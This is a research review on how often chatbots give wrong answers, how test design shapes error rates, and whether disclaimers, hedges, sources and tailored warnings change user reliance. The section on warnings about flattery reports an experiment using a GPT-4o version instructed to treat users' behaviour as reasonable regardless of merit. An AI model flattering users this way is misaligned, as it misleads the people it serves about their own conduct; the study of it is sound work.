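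More reasoning did not always help. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5 stayed near 45% at every setting. More reasoning tended to produce longer answers with more claims, and so more chances to be wrong.

Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to see when models decline to answer. The models declined more often when a painting or research paper was made up than when it was real but obscure. This fits the earlier finding that a familiar name can make a model less likely to decline. An obscure paper may have appeared in the training text just enough for the model to attempt an answer.

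### Audits of public chatbots

Benchmarks usually test a model directly, with instructions that the testers wrote. In an audit, people question the chatbots that the public uses and judge the replies.

In a study published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, researchers audited health advice from Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. They asked each chatbot 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, for a total of 250 answers. They called an answer problematic if an ordinary reader who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or come to harm. They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

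The result doesn't mean that half of today's health answers are wrong. The researchers collected the answers in February 2025, almost two years ago and fourteen months before publication. They wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which they acknowledge may have overstated how common bad answers are. They also counted an answer as problematic if it left out something important or gave unsupported claims the same weight as scientific evidence, even if it contained no false sentences.

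Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did much better on closed questions, which often had one correct answer. A benchmark of short, single-answer questions could therefore leave out the kind of question they answered worst.

The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. There were only two refusals in 250 questions, both from Meta AI, and the chatbots seldom added caveats. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list of references. Overall answer quality didn't differ significantly between the five, but with only 50 answers each, the audit could easily have missed a real difference. If half the answers in a random sample of 50 are problematic, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

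News is a harder test of whether a chatbot is up to date. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, based on more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure includes missing or misleading attribution, though many people took it as an error rate. Serious sourcing problems, which can make it hard to trace a story to its publisher, affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information, affected 20%, which is the better measure of how often the assistants got the news wrong.

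The most recent of these audits, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026), doesn't give an error rate. In August 2026, Full Fact asked several models about false claims and fake content circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and the royal family. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact wrote about the claims. So errors of this kind persist in 2026, and chatbots don't always use published corrections. But fact-checkers start from claims that are already misleading people, and these are a very small part of what people ask about.

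### How the choice of questions changes the rate

A chatbot can do well on a benchmark and badly in an audit, or the reverse, and both results can be correct. The public product may have a search engine and standing instructions that the benchmark leaves out, or it may run on a cheaper model than the one at the top of a leaderboard. An expert may also object to an omission that a grader comparing short answers would not consider.

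The choice of questions can matter more than any of these. Suppose a model answers 10,000 everyday questions and gets 300 wrong, an error rate of 3%. A tester who wants a harder set discards 9,400 questions that all the leading models answer correctly. The same model still gets 300 of the remaining 600 wrong, so its error rate is now 50%.

Testers have a good reason to choose questions that models often get wrong. If every model scores 97% or more, the test can't separate them, and most of the questions only confirm what the testers already know. An automated system generated the AA-Omniscience questions, tested them on models from many laboratories, and used the results to keep the set difficult. Kelly and colleagues chose the questions for Humanity's First Exam, their test of easy tasks, in a similar way. Scores on such tests are useful for ranking models and finding where they fail, but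 not for estimating how often users should expect a wrong answer.

Filtering can also distort the ranking. Suppose two models each get 300 of the 10,000 questions wrong, but never the same ones. If the tester keeps only the questions that the first model missed, the first scores 0% and the second scores 100%, though they are equally good. Using several models to choose the questions reduces this bias among those models. A later model that wasn't used to choose them still has an advantage, because some questions were chosen only because the older models happened to get them wrong. This may explain part of the improvement on AA-Omniscience since November 2025, though it could hardly account for the whole rise in the best accuracy from 39% to 67%.

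The choice of test questions can also make a chatbot look too accurate. A company that tests its customer-service chatbot only on questions from its published FAQ will find few errors, because the answers are already written down. But customers are more likely to use the chatbot when the FAQ hasn't helped. To estimate the error rate they will see, the company needs someone who knows the right answers to check the chatbot's replies to a random sample of real customer questions.

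## Do warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" change what people do?

Most people who use a chatbot see a short notice that its answers may be wrong. In experiments, general notices like this have usually made no measurable difference to whether people act on an answer. The exceptions come mainly from tasks in which people could work out the answer themselves.

### The wording of disclaimers

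When ChatGPT launched in 2022, new users saw three introductory screens. *Appendix 2*, a set of screenshots headed "ChatGPT Disclaimers", shows their text. On one screen, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "free research preview" and warned that it "may occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information" and was "not intended to give advice". On the others, OpenAI asked users to send feedback and not to share sensitive information in their conversations, which trainers might read.

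OpenAI later put a permanent line under the box where users type. One version reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", though the second sentence has varied slightly over time. Anthropic and Google have shown similar lines in Claude and Gemini. OpenAI's line drops the word "occasionally" and the sentence about advice from the 2022 screen, and adds an instruction to check. It doesn't explain which information is likely to be wrong or how to check it.

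OpenAI's help page is more specific, but users have to go looking for it. It lists typical errors, such as made-up quotations and studies, and warns that "Confidence isn't reliability". It also explains that ChatGPT may make up an answer when asked whether it wrote a particular essay.

A deployer can move the warning or remove it. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) describes a German university whose own chatbot showed its warning about false information only on the login page.

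Other disclaimers appear in the model's answer. The answer may include a statement that the model isn't a doctor, which describes the source of the advice, or a referral to a doctor, which gives the user something to do. Researchers who count medical disclaimers get very different results depending on which of these they include.

### How often models add medical disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested 17 language models on 500 common health questions, asking each model every question three times. It counted a disclaimer only if the answer made clear that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor did not count.

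The share of answers with a disclaimer was 26.3% for models from 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The researchers ran all the tests in early 2025, so the figures compare older models with newer ones. They don't show what users saw each year.

A few models have a large effect on this trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model from 2022, and most of its disclaimers were in answers about mental health. It added them to 80.7% of those answers but to only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers, while the other eight models from that year averaged little more than 1%, if all nine count equally. OpenAI's models show a steadier decline, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5.

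Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of answers about medical images with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 26.9% of its answers about mammograms, 68.8% about chest X-rays and 26.0% about skin images. Even with the other three models from 2025 at or near zero, the average should be about 10%.

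Nobody outside the companies knows why the disclaimers declined. Among the models that read images, the more accurate ones tended to add fewer disclaimers. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who suggests that companies may want users to worry less and use the product more. He argues that if users have to judge the advice themselves, "you basically free yourself of the obligation to provide the correct advice". This motive is plausible, but neither he nor Sharma and colleagues have direct evidence of it.

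Counting referrals to a professional as well as disclaimers gives almost the opposite result. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in Grok 3's answers to health questions, while Reis and colleagues found that 89% of its answers told the patient to consult a professional, in some cases urgently.

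*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent count, measures referrals to a professional and disclaimers separately in 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. Overall, 85% of the answers advised seeing a professional, and 11% stated that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified. The table gives the rates for some of the models when the question came from the patient.

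| Model | Answers that advise seeing a professional | Answers with a "not a doctor" statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 62% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |

Of the 41 models, 21 included a "not a doctor" statement in fewer than 2% of their answers. The models advised patients and caregivers to see a professional in 95% of answers, but gave that advice in 66% of answers to questions written as if by a clinician. The overall rate for this advice, 85%, may be a little high because a model judged the answers. In a sample that people also coded, the human coders found such advice in 74% of answers and the judging model found it in 85%.

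*DistressBench* (2026) tested how 25 models respond to people in crisis. The median model met 8.3% of the test's criteria for explicit disclaimers, and the best met 84.6%.

Some studies found disclaimers much more often. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports health disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about low back pain, but in only 28% of answers about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays, although Sharma and colleagues found none in the November 2024 version's answers about mammograms. So the rate depends heavily on the question as well as the model. Users can't rely on a chatbot to state its limits, but it will probably advise someone who describes symptoms to see a professional.

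### What a warning has to achieve

A warning about errors prevents harm only if the user notices it, understands it, and connects it with the answer on the screen. The user must then check the answer, find the error, and make a better decision.

Some users drop out at each step between reading a warning and catching an error, so a warning can protect few people even if no single step looks like a failure. Suppose that half of users read the warning, half of those doubt a particular wrong answer, half of those check it, and four in five of those who check find the error. The warning then protects 10 users in every 100.

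*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the research under three headings: scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means checking it against another source, which may not reveal the error. Reliance means letting the answer affect a decision. People can doubt an answer and still act on it, or reject one without checking it.

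All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. So when a warning has no effect on reliance, researchers often can't tell whether people missed the warning, ignored it, or tried to check the answer and failed. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects of those reviewed.

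Warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" are likely to have weak effects because they are the same for every answer and so can't help users tell which answers are wrong. They can make people follow less of the chatbot's advice in general, or prompt them to look for errors themselves.

### Experiments in which a general warning did nothing

In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 adults a conversation in which a fictional chatbot, ChatAI, answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. About half of the adults also saw a notice saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in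 advance to count as an effect.

Although 55% of participants failed a question about what they had read on the chatbot's sources, the results were much the same among those who passed, so inattention probably doesn't explain them. People's existing attitudes to chatbots predicted their ratings far better than the notice did. ChatAI's answers were correct and nobody had to make a decision, so the experiment tested whether a notice lowers people's opinion of good information, but not whether it protects them from bad information.

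*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) measured the warning's effect on decisions. The researchers gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, they showed an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Half of the students also saw a prominent copy of ChatGPT's warning. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

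The paper's title overstates the evidence. The students rejected ChatGPT's advice about 85% of the time even without a warning, so there was little overreliance to reduce. The researchers had also deliberately made every case ambiguous, so changing a diagnosis wasn't necessarily a mistake. Taken at face value, the margin of error allows for the warning lowering the rate of changes to about 8% or raising it to about 32%. The warning may have encouraged some thought. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't, though this difference could be due to chance.

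In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write a misleading, one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich eventually benefit everyone. In their first experiment, 603 American adults read either this article or an unrelated one, and then rated statements about the economy. The misleading article moved people's views towards its claims. Adding ChatGPT's standard warning after it had no significant effect on those views or on people's trust in AI-generated information.

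One group read a longer passage before the article, explaining that AI systems can repeat human biases and make things up. This lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general, but the article's false claim influenced them about as much as it influenced people who had read no warning. Spearing and colleagues suggest that they didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the claim.

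A second experiment, with 620 people, supports that explanation. Some participants read a new article full of invented experts and statistics, followed by a 77-word correction. The correction mentioned that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it outlined the main criticisms of trickle-down economics. It reduced the article's influence. In a group that read both the general passage and the correction, the remaining influence was too small to detect. But a chatbot can't attach such a correction to a wrong answer unless somebody already knows the answer is wrong.

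The participants in these experiments had few chances to follow a warning to verify information, because the surveys moved straight on to the next question. The results show that a warning alone seldom changes people's judgement, but they can't show how often people use a search engine after seeing one.

### Warnings about flattery

The largest experiment tested warnings about sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. A quarter saw no warning, and the rest saw one of three banners that stayed above the chat throughout.

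Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how right they had been in the conflict, and whether they should do something to repair it. The table shows how far each banner moved the average rating compared with no banner, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people's ratings vary). Differences of about 0.2 are usually considered small.

| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Perceived objectivity | Belief in being right | Intention to repair |
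|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is AI, not human | Within 0.08 of zero | Within 0.08 of zero | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus a warning of harm to relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The two explicit banners significantly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but none of the banners significantly changed how right people thought they had been or whether they meant to make amends.

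The two effects are nearly the same size, although the one on objectivity (−0.11) is statistically significant and the one on belief in being right (−0.09) is not. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. For belief in being right, the margins of error for the two explicit banners extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit of 0.15. It does show that any benefit is small, even when the banner names the exact problem and stays on screen.

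Flattery may also be harder to resist than a factual error. The banners did not change how understood and cared for people felt, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through those feelings. People also tend to think that a bias affects others more than themselves. A false date doesn't make people feel understood or cared for, so these results can't settle how well warnings about factual mistakes work.

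### Experiments in which a warning helped

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found a benefit in one of two tasks. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice at random so that people got both good and bad examples, and paid a bonus for correct answers.

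One group saw plain advice. A second saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify the information because the model might lack the full context. A third saw advice with the model's most uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. A fourth saw advice that implied an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out.

The experiment measured more than overreliance, because people can reduce overreliance simply by ignoring the chatbot. Its main measure was the share of good advice that people followed divided by the share of bad advice they followed. The table gives a hypothetical example.

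| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| A warning that makes people follow less advice of every kind | 45% | 30% | 1.5 |
| A warning that leads to useful checks | 60% | 30% | 2.0 |

Both hypothetical warnings reduce overreliance by the same amount, but only the one in the last row helps people tell good advice from bad. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, people shown the other warning miss out on about 28 good answers for every bad one they avoid. That may be worthwhile when they are asking about drug doses, but hardly when they are asking for recipes.

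On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer was the only one of the three measures that significantly improved this ratio. On the jars, it made people move their estimates less towards the chatbot's number, but they got no better at telling good advice from bad. A likely reason is that people can check an argument by rereading the question but can't count the beans in a photograph.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. For each of three measures, Bo and colleagues compared the ratio once on the LSAT and three times on the jars, using a different definition of reliance each time. With 12 comparisons, one success could be luck. The disclaimer also didn't significantly raise the share of correct final answers. Across all groups, people got 36% of the LSAT questions right alone and 46% after seeing the advice. They could have reached 62% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the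 chatbot's.

The disclaimer changed what people did on both tasks, so it is odd that Blanchard and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

In an earlier classroom study, *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Jessica Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave students in a database course in Canada access to a GPT-4 tutor for a bonus assignment, which 199 students completed. For about half of them, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy. On the question the researchers studied most closely, the tutor was often misleading, and students' scores fell after they used it, by an average of 0.14 marks out of 1 without the reminders and 0.05 with them.

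The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Students who saw the reminders also wrote longer messages to the tutor (26 words on average, against 22), perhaps because they explained their problem more fully. Their trust in the tutor was no different. If the effect is real, the reminders changed behaviour without changing opinions, the reverse of what Ibrahim and colleagues reported for flattery. But because the tutor's advice on this question was mostly poor, the experiment couldn't show whether the reminders would also have led students to ignore good advice.

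None of the students mentioned the reminders when asked for comments. Many wanted a more reliable tutor or links to the course material, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's responsibility. The students had become more confident in their answers after using the tutor, even though their scores had fallen.

Other evidence in favour of warnings is less direct. Hannig and colleagues cite earlier research in which warnings helped people detect hallucinations more often. In their own survey, 116 people who used both ChatGPT and the university's chatbot reported noticing fewer hallucinations in the university's version, which had no warning during the conversation. The missing warning may have made them less alert, but the chatbot also carried the university's logo and people trusted it more, so the survey can't separate the warning's effect from the brand's. In a 2019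 experiment by Spence and colleagues, raising doubts about the accuracy of a robot that delivered news made people find its message less credible and discouraged them from acting on it.

### What happens after the hundredth warning

Nearly all of these experiments lasted minutes, while a regular user sees the warning under the chat box every day. People learn to ignore an alarm that usually turns out to be unnecessary, which is called alarm fatigue. If 3% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a user who ignores the warning still gets a correct answer 97 times in 100. Bo and colleagues raise this problem in both of their studies. They expect disclaimers to work best for new users and in short or occasional interactions, and suggest that varying the wording or showing the warning only when errors are likely might make the effect last longer.

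Most medical students in a 2026 study have probably seen ChatGPT's warning many times, so even the group shown no warning had likely been warned before. An experiment like this measures the effect of one more reminder and can't show what people would do if they had never learned that chatbots make mistakes.

Some writers argue that disclaimers can backfire by making a chatbot look honest. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports that some participants took a disclaimer as a sign that the system knew its limits. This is weak evidence, because it comes from comments written by some of the study's 52 participants, who were mostly men and mostly had advanced degrees. The placement of the disclaimer made no significant difference. The main measure also seems unreliable, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the 3.23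 to 3.40 reported by those who saw one.

In larger experiments, disclaimers did not appear to increase trust by making a chatbot look more honest. The explicit banners about flattery lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot, and ChatGPT's standard warning had no significant effect on trust in the experiment by Spearing and colleagues. Disclaimers may still reassure some people, but there is no good evidence that they do so on average.

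### The case for keeping disclaimers

A general disclaimer takes almost no effort to add, and none of these experiments found that one led people to worse decisions. The evidence also does not rule out a small benefit. With 100 people in each group, as in the study by Spearing and colleagues, an experiment will usually miss an effect much smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.1 reliably takes about 1,600 people per group, more than any of these studies had.

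A warning that has a small effect can still matter if very many people see it. If a million people receive a wrong answer and the warning prompts one in 200 to check it and find the error, it helps 5,000 people, though the other 995,000 will behave much as before. New users have the most to gain, because some may not know that a chat model can make up a fluent answer.

The danger lies in what a company might leave undone because it has a disclaimer. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels may give a false sense of protection. Blanchard and colleagues add that the organisation that posts the warning also advertises the product, and an advertisement that presents a chatbot as reliable encourages people to skip the check that the disclaimer asks for. (Whether the disclaimer protects the company in court is a separate matter.)

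Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Putting one in every answer may not work, because readers soon get used to a repeated sentence and can easily skip it. Adapting it to the case makes more sense. In tests by Reis and colleagues, all four models gave more urgent referrals when the symptoms were more serious. A referral such as "Go to the emergency department now" depends on what the patient has described and tells them where to get the answer checked. Reis and colleagues did not test whether patients would follow that advice.

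## Do more specific signals work better than a general warning?

A signal helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often with the wrong ones. The general warning under the chat box doesn't help in this way because it appears with every answer.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and a user normally accepts them all. A general warning that halves the user's trust might lead them to accept only half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. A more specific signal might flag 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 5 of the 90 right ones.

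| What the user does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong, as a share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Halves trust in everything | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| Rejects the 13 flagged answers | 85 | 2 | 2.3% |
| Checks the 13 flagged answers and drops the wrong ones | 90 | 2 | 2.2% |

The general warning removes five errors but also 45 good answers, and the answers that remain are no more reliable than before. A user who responds to the warning by checking answers at random needs about 80 checks to find eight errors, but can find the same eight in 13 checks by following the flags.

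This calculation works for any signal. Before the user sees a flag, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 9. The flag appears on 80% of wrong answers and 5.6% of right ones, so it is 14.4 times as common on wrong answers. Multiplying the odds by 14.4 gives 1.6 to 1, so 62% of flagged answers are wrong. A warning on every answer has a multiplier of 1, so it doesn't change the odds.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

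One obvious signal to try is a hedge in the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web. Three groups also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these from real Microsoft Copilot answers, and half were wrong. One group saw only plain answers. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but…"). A fourth group saw no AI answers.

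| Group | Correct overall | Correct when the engine was right | Correct when the engine was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges on half | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly improved overall accuracy compared with plain answers, but impersonal hedges did not. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in accuracy, so this is weak evidence that first-person wording works better. It might plausibly do so because people who saw first-person hedges more often attributed the doubt to the system's own limits, while those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting sources.

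Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

Random hedges helped here largely because the engine was wrong half the time. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by about 8 points when the engine was wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 points when the engine was right. If the engine had been right 90% of the time, the same effects would have lowered overall accuracy by roughly two points. An accurate chatbot therefore has to hedge mainly on its wrong answers for its hedges to help.

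Hedging also has a commercial drawback. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for people who saw plain answers).

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

One way to decide where to hedge is to use the model's own probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches the user. Their 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

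The researchers then took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and measured how often the right one had the higher confidence. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60, so most of the information about reliability in the models' internal confidence was missing from the text.

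In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence followed the wording, as one would hope. It also rose with length, although a longer explanation didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. (Both scores are low because the wording in this experiment had no connection with the model's actual confidence.)

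To estimate the effect of matching a model's wording to its confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. In these ratings, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation from existing ratings, since nobody used a chatbot designed to match the two.

Matching did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions, because most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model even when they doubted its answer. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

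In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) want developers to train models to match their stated confidence to how consistently they would answer. "I'm confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm uncertain" would mean that it might well give a conflicting one. The model would need to report only its own uncertainty, which is easier than knowing whether the answer is true.

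It is still hard to train a model to signal doubt only when it doesn't know something. Training examples are fixed, but the model's knowledge changes as it learns, so an example of "I don't know" may teach it to doubt a fact it has since learned. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging at every rare name, that could be mistaken for awareness of what it knows.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

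People often ask a chatbot to explain its answer or give its sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people in the United States eight yes-or-no questions each and showed them answers from Theta, a fictional model that was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three real web pages, some with both and some with neither. The last column of the table shows the calculated scores if Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way.

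| Theta's answer came with | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong | Correct if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 63% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 72% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 69% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 74% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources on their own made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as a useful signal should. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people evaluate it.

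Sources alone protected people best when Theta was wrong. But by these figures, adding an explanation to the sources raises overall accuracy once the model is right more than about 57% of the time, because people then accept more of its correct answers. People might treat a reliable model differently from Theta, so the last column is only a rough guide. Kim and colleagues also chose unusually hard questions, ones that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly.

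Even with sources and no explanation, people gave the wrong answer 68% of the time when Theta was wrong. Of the 308 participants, 189 didn't click on a source in any of the four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of that gap may be because careful people click more. Sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

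Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People gave the right answer 30% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 17% when it was consistent. There were only three such explanations, so the difference may be partly due to the questions. More strikingly, about 70% of responses still agreed with an answer that its own explanation had refuted.

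### Who checks, and what they check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that whether people checked an answer depended much more on the person than on how doubtful the answer looked. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and used a browser extension to record the pages that people opened. Of the 199, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 never visited any.

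Whether people checked an answer did not detectably depend on whether it was correct. People who trusted chatbots in general checked less. People checked more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but this judgment was a poor guide because it also led them to reject correct answers.

Consulting another AI tool predicted better answers, but visiting more ordinary websites didn't. This may not hold for everyday questions, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web sources conflict or only partly fit, such as which global investment firm had committed $5 billion to an India-focused fund in 2025. No firm had, but a quick search turns up several plausible wrong answers.

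The chatbot in this experiment gave links with its answers, but the linked pages made up only about 1% of the non-AI pages people visited. If people rarely open a chatbot's citations, they will rarely notice when one doesn't support the claim beside it.

Some people take the link itself as confirmation. In the medical experiment, participants said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on their own reading of the linked sources, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One explained that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, "I assumed it was the right answer". An unsupported citation can easily mislead someone who checks only the title, since the page is real and its title is on the right subject.

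Citations that don't support the claims attached to them have become a larger part of the problem as chatbots have gained search engines. In Fan and colleagues' HalluHard test, search removed most bad references but left many claims that the cited source didn't support, so a user has to find and read the relevant passage, not just check that the link works. The links in the Theta experiment mostly led to accurate, relevant pages, so its results show the effect of mostly good sources. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

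### Warnings about a particular answer

A warning could also describe the suspected mistake. Zhu, Chang and Kuik (2025) tried this in *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI*, using a system that retrieves passages from an American history textbook and has a model answer questions from them. Of the 18 answers they prepared, six were correct, six had subtle errors or biased language, and six had plain factual errors. Participants saw either no warning, ChatGPT's standard warning, or a warning about the specific problem in the answer.

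| Warning | Accuracy, correct answers | Accuracy, subtle errors | Accuracy, plain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 64% | 56% |
| Standard | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Tailored | 100% | 89% | 81% |

This was a pilot with 18 participants. If the three groups were equal in size, each percentage comes from six people answering six questions each, and the gap between 69% and 81% is four answers out of 36. The groups differed significantly overall (p = 0.006), but that test doesn't establish that tailored warnings work better than the standard one. The researchers also prepared the errors in advance, so the pilot didn't test how well the warnings would work if the system had to find the errors first.

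Some participants found the warnings confusing, and one asked, "Why can't you just provide us the right answer". The question is fair because software that can identify the exact mistake can often correct the answer before anyone sees it. A tailored warning is most useful when the software can find a problem but can't resolve it, for instance when two retrieved documents contradict each other.

### Telling people where a system tends to fail

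A deployer may know which kinds of question its chatbot gets wrong without knowing which individual answers are wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether sharing this knowledge helps. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. The AI was a simulated classifier, not a chat model. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on 3 of 10 items from two weak categories, such as very short reviews or two similar species of woodpecker. Some participants saw notes on the weak items, for example that the model was 20% accurate for that type.

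People who had the AI and the notes were significantly more accurate than people with no AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people working alone already scored about 90%. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without the notes on any of the three tasks. Blanchard and colleagues' summary, that such descriptions improved verification and appropriate reliance across three domains, therefore overstates the results.

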